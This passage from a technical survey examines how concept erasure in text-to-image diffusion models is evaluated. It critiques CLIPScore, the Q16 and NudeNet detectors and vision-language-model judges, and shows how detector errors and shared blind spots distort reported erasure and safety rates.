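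### Do embedding scores predict the pictures?

Measuring both embedding scores and rates of unsafe images for a dozen altered encoders could answer this, but nobody seems to have published such a study. Existing results allow a few rougher comparisons.

When Safe-CLIP used ViSU's unsafe test captions to search a gallery of safe and unsafe images, it ranked the matching unsafe image first in 47.7% of cases. When Stable Diffusion used Safe-CLIP's encoder with the same kind of captions, only 3.6% of the pictures were unsafe. Anyone relying on the retrieval score would have expected far more unsafe pictures.

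In the retrieval test, the embeddings of unsafe captions and unsafe images had both shifted, but the generator's U-Net is unchanged. It was trained on the original text encoder's hidden states, so it generates a safe image if the altered encoder gives an unsafe caption hidden states similar to those the original gave a safe one. Pairing the altered text encoder with the original image encoder would imitate image generation much better than the published retrieval test does.

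I2P shows the opposite error. Its prompts may look harmless in CLIP's space but still produce unsafe pictures because of what the U-Net learned. No test on the encoder alone could detect this.

For everyday objects, the two kinds of score agree better. Yang and colleagues applied CLIPErase to a version of CLIP with the same patch size as Stable Diffusion's, and accuracy fell to 0% for apples, bicycles, chairs and elephants. The detector found these objects in 2% to 8% of generated pictures. However, the classification test may have used differently trained encoders. It also couldn't have predicted which object would be hardest to remove, since all four scored 0%.

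Saha and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence. Before erasing a concept, many methods list related words to erase with it, often choosing words close to the target in CLIP's space. Saha and colleagues instead choose words by their effect on the generator. For every token $v$ in the text encoder's vocabulary, they compute how it steers the U-Net, $\epsilon_c(v)-\epsilon_u$, and summarise this difference across layers and steps as a vector. They then choose the tokens whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity with the target's.

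In Saha and colleagues' tests, choosing words this way led to a more robust erasure than ReCARE, a method that searches in CLIP's space. The two methods differ in other ways, so the choice of words may not account for the whole gap. Saha and colleagues also still use CLIP to check that pictures made from the chosen words show the target. Even so, the result fits the structure of the generator, because two words can be close in the projected space and still push the U-Net in different directions.

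### Generators with other text encoders

Nearly all the results above come from Stable Diffusion v1.4, released in 2022, which uses a single CLIP encoder to process the whole prompt. Later generators depend less on CLIP, or not at all.

| Generator | What reads the prompt |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 (2022) | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0 (2022) | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | CLIP ViT-L/14 and a larger OpenCLIP encoder |
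| Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | both of these and T5, a language model trained on text alone |
| FLUX.1 (2024) | T5, with one vector for the whole prompt from CLIP ViT-L/14 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that can process images |
| FLUX.2 (2025) | a language model from Mistral that can process images |

In Stable Diffusion XL, a developer would have to alter two encoders. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, T5 would still pass on every unsafe word after CLIP was altered. How much the swap would achieve there depends on which encoder the image-making network relies on for the unsafe content, and swapping one encoder at a time could measure this. The last two generators have no CLIP encoder to replace. Companies that keep their generators closed often don't say what processes the prompts.

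Safe-CLIP's cosine loss for captions requires no images, so a developer could also use it to train T5. The contrastive losses would need changes, because T5 has no paired image encoder that shares its embedding space. For the same reason, a researcher couldn't test the altered T5 with image-text similarity, retrieval or zero-shot classification, but could still use probes or count the unsafe pictures a generator makes with it.

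Recent work on erasure in these generators often changes the network that makes the image. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) modifies FLUX's 12-billion-parameter network, training it using only the finished picture instead of the prediction at each step. Kim and colleagues extended their method to Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1. Such methods don't require the text encoder to share a space with images, so they can remain usable as generators move away from CLIP.

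## CLIP as the judge of generated images

CLIP can score pictures from any generator, even one that doesn't contain CLIP, because it needs only the finished picture and a text. Researchers therefore use it to test erasures made in any part of a generator. They alter the generator, produce pictures from a set of prompts, and use an unaltered CLIP to compare each picture with its prompt. The scores depend on both how well the erasure worked and how well CLIP detects the concept.

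### CLIPScore and its two uses

The usual measure is CLIPScore. For a picture with embedding $x$ and a text with embedding $y$, it is

$$\text{CLIPScore}=2.5\,\max(\cos(x,y),\,0)$$

The erasure papers below leave out the factor of 2.5, so a score of 0.256 in one of them would be 0.64 by the formula.

Researchers use the CLIP score in two ways. On prompts that name the erased concept, they take a low score as a sign that the concept is gone. This inference is flawed, because a picture can fail to match its prompt for many reasons. On harmless prompts, they take a high score as a sign that the generator still draws what users ask for. This is fairly safe, since a picture that matches its prompt well can't be badly broken.

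### When the lowest score wins

Fuchi and Takagi (2024) raised this objection in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* after testing their own method, which erases a concept from Stable Diffusion v1.5 by altering only its CLIP text encoder. They train the encoder on four photographs of the target so that the generator predicts noise less accurately for captions that name the target. They stop after a few passes so that little else changes. Erasure takes seven or eight seconds, compared with an hour for a version of ESD.

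One study erased "Eiffel Tower" with its own method and three others, then computed the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of generated images and prompts for the Eiffel Tower and two other landmarks.

| Method | Eiffel Tower | Tokyo Tower | Triumphal arch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.256 | 0.283 | 0.286 |
| UCE | 0.213 | 0.241 | 0.284 |
| Fuchi and Takagi | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.281 |
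| SPM | 0.190 | 0.277 | 0.283 |
| ESD | 0.111 | 0.177 | 0.274 |

In the published examples, all four methods removed the Eiffel Tower, although ESD ranks clearly first if the lowest score on the target marks the best erasure. ESD and SPM replaced the tower with something unrelated to the prompt, UCE with a view of Paris, and Fuchi and Takagi's method with a different tower. A view of Paris shares more with the words "Eiffel Tower" than an unrelated picture does, so it scores higher. Among pictures without the tower, a lower score therefore means that less of the rest of the prompt survived, and a generator that produced only noise could score lower than all four methods. Fuchi and Takagi conclude that CLIPScore is unsuitable for evaluating concept erasure.

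They have some stake in this conclusion because their method does not win by the usual reading of the scores. SPM scores lower than their method on the target and higher on both other landmarks. Their preference for a tower over an unrelated picture is also partly a matter of taste, since a company that wants its trademark removed may not care what replaces it. They argue that the right answer is whatever a generator retrained without the concept would draw, but they could not build such a generator.

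The objection holds whichever method is best. A score of 0.111 is good evidence that the Eiffel Tower is absent, because it lies in the range of unrelated pairs, but it is no evidence that the picture is a sensible response to the prompt. A score of 0.212 doesn't settle whether the tower is absent, because it is only 0.044 below the score of pictures that show the tower, and captions with a wrong detail can score as high as correct ones. An average also doesn't show how many pictures failed. Ten pictures at 0.212 have the same average as five at 0.256 and five at 0.168, and the five at 0.256 may all show the tower.

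The other columns supply some of the missing information. ESD lowered the score for Tokyo Tower by 0.106, far more than any other method, so it damaged a neighbouring concept as well as lowering the target's score. A reader who considered both uses of CLIPScore would not have ranked ESD first.

### A separate verdict on the concept

In *TILDE*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) offer what amounts to an answer to Fuchi and Takagi, though they don't present it as one. They use another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to decide whether the concept is present. This vision-language model (a language model that can process images) answers a yes-or-no question about each picture. The unlearning accuracy is the share of pictures without the concept.

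They keep CLIPScore for the same prompts but treat a higher score as better instead of worse. If Pikachu has been erased and a prompt asks for Pikachu surfing at sunset, the image should still show surfing and a sunset. A generator that had forgotten nothing would score highest, so this reading makes sense only alongside a judgment of whether the image still shows the erased concept.

| Verdict of the vision-language model | CLIPScore stays fairly high | CLIPScore falls sharply |
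|---|---|---|
| Concept present | Erasure failed | Erasure failed and the picture got worse |
| Concept absent | The rest of the prompt probably survived | The picture is irrelevant or broken |

Even in the best case, the CLIP score should fall somewhat, because the picture lacks the subject of the prompt. A cleaner test would remove the concept from the prompt and score the picture against what remains, such as "surfing at sunset".

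The results for three artistic styles show that CLIP's judgment alone has the same flaw as a low CLIPScore. George and colleagues also measured how often the generator still produced related and general concepts. The accuracy was 89% on the original generator.

| Method | Style absent | Related concepts present | General concepts present |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 29% | 93% | 87% |
| Concept Ablation | 86% | 72% | 87% |
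| MACE | 100% | 3% | 1% |
| TILDE | 88% | 76% | 84% |

MACE has perfect unlearning accuracy because it produces hardly anything recognisable. Detecting the concept more accurately does not solve the problem Fuchi and Takagi described. Researchers also have to measure what the model can still generate, preferably on prompts close to the erased concept, where damage is most likely.

George and colleagues add a measure called FADE, which needs no judge of pictures at all. It compares the altered generator with a reference that lacks the concept:

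$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}\left[\log\frac{p_r(x)}{p_u(x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_u}\left[\log\frac{p_u(x)}{p_r(x)}\right]$$

Here $p_r(x)$ and $p_u(x)$ are the probabilities that the reference and the altered generator assign to picture $x$ for a given prompt. The value is zero only if the two generators behave identically, and researchers can estimate it from their errors in predicting noise. This is close to the comparison that Fuchi and Takagi wanted, but it can't safely replace the other scores. For example, on styles, Scissorhands has a FADE of 150, almost as good as TILDE's 130, although it produces general concepts in only 30% of pictures.

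### Q16 and NudeNet

Researchers testing for unsafe content want to know whether a picture is harmful, which CLIPScore doesn't measure. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam et al., 2026) reproduces results from MJ-Bench, a benchmark in which judges pick the safer of two pictures. Excluding ties, CLIP picked the safer one in 33.3% of cases, which is worse than chance, presumably because the unsafe picture often matches the prompt better.

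Most studies therefore use classifiers trained on unsafe images, most commonly Q16 and NudeNet. Q16 detects inappropriate content in general. It compares a picture's CLIP ViT-L/14 embedding with prompts, much as zero-shot classification does, but the prompts are learned in training instead of written by a person. It flags a picture if the score exceeds a threshold, which Kil and colleagues set at 0.7. NudeNet is a neural network that detects only nudity and does not use CLIP.

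Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues tested whether HySAC, their CLIP model with a separate region for unsafe content, could also work as a classifier, and measured the errors of both filters in the same test. They used 1,000 images from the NudeNet dataset and a mixed set of 442 images with several kinds of unsafe content and safe images for comparison. CLIP-classifier and CLIP-distance are two other filters that use CLIP embeddings.

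| Classifier | Nudity, missed | Mixed set, missed | Mixed set, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 71.5% | 29.4% | 8.3% |
| NudeNet | 8.8% | 24.6% | 4.5% |
| CLIP-classifier | 2.7% | 11.0% | 0.1% |
| CLIP-distance | 13.6% | 22.1% | 2.0% |
| HySAC | 0.5% | 6.8% | 16.5% |

Q16 missed most of the nudity. Kil and colleagues note that its prompts were not trained specifically to detect nudity, and they use Q16 only for other kinds of harm. CLIP-classifier missed only 2.7% of the same images, so CLIP's embeddings do contain the information that Q16's learned prompts miss.

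NudeNet's 8.8% miss rate is probably too low, since the images come from the data used to build the detector. Each classifier's accuracy and miss rate add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that all the images in this set are unsafe. If so, the set can't be used to measure false alarms.

The figures for the mixed set may be unreliable. A classifier's accuracy on a whole set must lie between its accuracy on the unsafe images and its accuracy on the safe ones. For Q16, those are 70.6% and 91.7%, but the same table lists its overall accuracy as 65.3%. The entries for CLIP-classifier and HySAC have the same problem. Either at least one number in each of these rows is wrong, or the columns refer to different subsets.

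Error rates can also differ a lot between real and generated pictures. In the encoder-swap experiment with Safe-CLIP, Q16 and NudeNet together flagged only 3.6% of the pictures generated from ViSU captions as unsafe. If a flag from either detector was enough, Q16's false-alarm rate on those pictures cannot have been near 8.3%, because it would then have flagged more than 3.6% of them even if all were safe. A researcher who applies an error rate measured on photographs to generated pictures may therefore correct a result in the wrong direction.

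### How missed detections change an erasure rate

In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) define the erasure rate as the share of generated images in which a detector does not find the concept. They use CLIPScore only to check that images still match their prompts. They also warn that an attack on an erased model can appear to succeed by fooling the detector. The same caution applies to erasure, since an image that still shows the concept counts as a success if the detector misses it.

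If a share $p$ of the pictures shows the concept, and the detector misses a share $m$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, it flags

$$r=p(1-m)+(1-p)f$$

and the reported erasure rate is $1-r$. Suppose that 60% of pictures show nudity before an erasure and 20% after it. The true erasure rate is then 80%, and the erasure has removed two thirds of the unsafe pictures. The table shows what a detector without false alarms would report. Its miss rates of 30% and 70% are invented, but close to Q16's rates on the two sets above.

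| True rate, before and after | Missed, before and after | Flagged, before and after | Reported erasure rate | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20% | 0%, 0% | 60%, 20% | 80% | 67% |
| 60%, 20% | 30%, 30% | 42%, 14% | 86% | 67% |
| 60%, 20% | 30%, 70% | 42%, 6% | 94% | 86% |
| 60%, 60% | 30%, 70% | 42%, 18% | 82% | 57% |

If the miss rate is the same before and after erasure, the erasure rate is too high but the relative reduction is correct, which is a good reason to report the rate before erasure as well. If the miss rate changes, neither figure is reliable. In the last row, the altered generator produces as many unsafe pictures as the original, but the detector flags fewer than half as many.

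The detector's miss rate could plausibly rise after an erasure. The erasure probably removes the most obvious pictures first, and those that remain may be darker, more stylised or partly covered. It might also push the generator towards pictures that differ from the ordinary photographs the detector was trained on. The miss rate could instead fall, for instance if the erasure blocked subtle content but not blatant content, and the detector's results would then understate the erasure's effect.

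False alarms distort the result in the other direction, and they matter most when the erasure works best. With Q16's listed rates on the mixed set, if the share of truly unsafe pictures fell from 60% to 5%, the share flagged would fall from 45.7% to 11.4%. This would make a 92% reduction look like 75%, and most of the pictures flagged after the erasure would be harmless.

Researchers can undo both errors if they know the rates:

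$$p=\frac{r-f}{1-m-f}$$

The original and the altered generator each need their own values of $m$ and $f$. People would have to label a random sample of pictures from each generator, including pictures the detector passed as safe, because checking only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but no misses.

### Blind spots shared by the judge and the erasure

The miss rate is especially likely to rise if the same CLIP model was also used for the erasure. Suppose 100 pictures show an unwanted concept and CLIP recognises it in 90 of them. An erasure guided by CLIP's scores removes those 90 and leaves the other 10. CLIP then detects the concept in none of the remaining pictures, so the erasure appears perfect. A detector that also misses 10% of cases, but whose misses are unrelated to CLIP's, would find about nine of the ten.

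TILDE shows how CLIP can enter the training of a generator. George and colleagues compute the average cosine $s$ between a generated picture and several short descriptions of the target, such as "Pikachu" and "a photo of Pikachu". The picture then gets a penalty of

$$E=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s\le\tau\\ \lambda\left(e^{\alpha(s-\tau)}-1\right) & \text{if } s>\tau\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ set the strength and steepness. The aim is a generator that produces each picture with its old probability multiplied by $e^{-E}$ and rescaled. For Pikachu, the threshold $\tau$ is 0.22. A picture that shows Pikachu in a form CLIP hardly recognises, with a cosine of 0.21, gets no penalty.

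George and colleagues needed the threshold. Without it, Pikachu disappeared completely, but the generator produced related concepts in only 8% of pictures and general ones in 49%. The threshold protects harmless pictures, but also any pictures of the target that are poorly recognised.

Using the vision-language model avoids a circular test. If the researchers had used CLIPScore to show that Pikachu was gone, they would have measured roughly what they had trained on. They acknowledge that CLIP may be too weak a signal for ambiguous concepts or concepts made of several parts. This is a serious limit for harms such as one person attacking another, because CLIP encodes relations poorly.

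The same problem arises less directly when the text encoder is altered. Safe-CLIP fine-tunes ViT-L/14, and Q16 uses the same model's image encoder. That model's text and image encoders were trained together on the same captions, so both may poorly represent a kind of harm that the captions rarely described. The fine-tuning might then leave that harm in the generator, and Q16 might fail to detect it in the images.

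The choice of prompts can introduce the same bias before any erasure. For each kind of harm, Kil and colleagues took the 60 I2P prompts with the highest Q16 toxicity scores. This selection probably leaves out prompts whose unsafe images Q16 tends to miss, so using a different judge on the results cannot show how a method handles those prompts.

A vision-language model may also depend on CLIP. LLaVA, for example, processes images with CLIP's image encoder. It can apply more knowledge to what the encoder detects, but it can't use details the encoder discarded.

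### A judge with four answers

Detectors such as NudeNet sort pictures into only two classes, and random noise counts as safe. Kil and colleagues therefore use a newer vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to sort pictures into four. For nudity, they define "not relevant" as a picture with no human figure, "safe" as a fully covered person, "partial" as some exposure and "full" as explicit nudity. The safety rate is the share of pictures labelled "safe" or "partial", so a picture without a person does not count as a success.

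They developed this judge alongside their own erasure method, EBSG, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged and steers unsafe regions of each picture towards safe content. The table compares the two judges on the same pictures, made from 79 prompts in Ring-A-Bell, a collection designed to get around safety measures. RECE alters the generator's weights, while SAFREE with SGF only steers the generation.

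| Method | Flagged by NudeNet | Full nudity | Not relevant | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 63.3% | 50.6% | 3.8% | 45.6% |
| RECE | 8.9% | 0.0% | 45.6% | 54.4% |
| SAFREE with SGF | 1.3% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 84.8% |
| EBSG | 11.4% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 96.2% |

RECE ranks above EBSG under NudeNet, but the four labels show that its low rate comes partly from pictures with no person in them, which make up nearly half of its output. The contrast is even sharper for self-harm with SLD at its strongest setting. Q16 flagged 13.3% of its pictures, compared with 81.7% for the original generator, which was the best result of any method in that test. However, the safety rate fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, the worst result of any method.

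The usual check on harmless prompts would not have revealed RECE's failure. The average CLIP cosine between its images and their COCO captions was 0.255, compared with 0.268 for the original generator and 0.263 for EBSG. A generator can draw ordinary scenes well and still produce irrelevant pictures for sensitive prompts, so researchers should measure relevance on the same prompts they use to measure safety.

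The new safety rate also has problems. "Partial" includes lingerie and topless people, so a strict operator might reject some of the 96.2% of EBSG's pictures that count as safe. The rate and NudeNet disagree partly because they differ in how strictly they classify such pictures. "Not relevant" includes sensible pictures as well as broken ones. When Kil and colleagues added noise during generation to test EBSG, they inspected every picture with that label and found all of them coherent. A peaceful landscape generated for a self-harm prompt would count against a method, although many operators would accept it.

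The ranking of methods also depends on the judge. EBSG has the highest safety rate on all four collections of nudity prompts, while SAFREE with SGF has the lowest NudeNet rate on all four. Kil and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in ranking does not show which judge is right about a particular picture.

### Agreement with people

To check their judge, Kil and colleagues asked 20 people to label 400 generated pictures covering eight kinds of harm. They kept the 328 pictures with at least three votes and compared the majority label with the model's. The two matched exactly for 62.2% of these pictures. If "safe" and "partial" count as one label, as they do in the safety rate, agreement rises to 82.6%.

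| Kind of harm | Exact agreement | With "safe" and "partial" merged |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 83.7% | 93.0% |
| Violence | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Illegal activity | 60.5% | 88.4% |
| Self-harm | 61.5% | 82.1% |
| Hate | 57.1% | 78.6% |
| Harassment | 45.0% | 70.0% |

The model does best on nudity, which is visible in a single body, and worst on harassment, which depends on how people in the picture relate to each other. Kil and colleagues don't say how often the raters agreed with each other, so part of the gap may be because people also find some categories hard to apply.

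The model's errors mostly exaggerate harm. People labelled 34 of the pictures as full violations, and the model found 32 of those, but it also gave that label to 53 others. It missed only 6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 18% of the remaining pictures. Overall, it labelled 26% of the pictures as full violations, while people labelled 10%. The false-alarm rate must be much lower for nudity, since the model found full nudity in only 2.5% of EBSG's pictures and none of RECE's.

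The label "not relevant" was the most reliable. The human majority agreed with the model on all 79 pictures to which it gave this label, and chose the label for only four others. This agreement supports the main advantage over a two-way detector, but the raters saw pictures only from the original generator, SAFREE and EBSG. They saw none from RECE, the method whose result on Ring-A-Bell depends most on that label.
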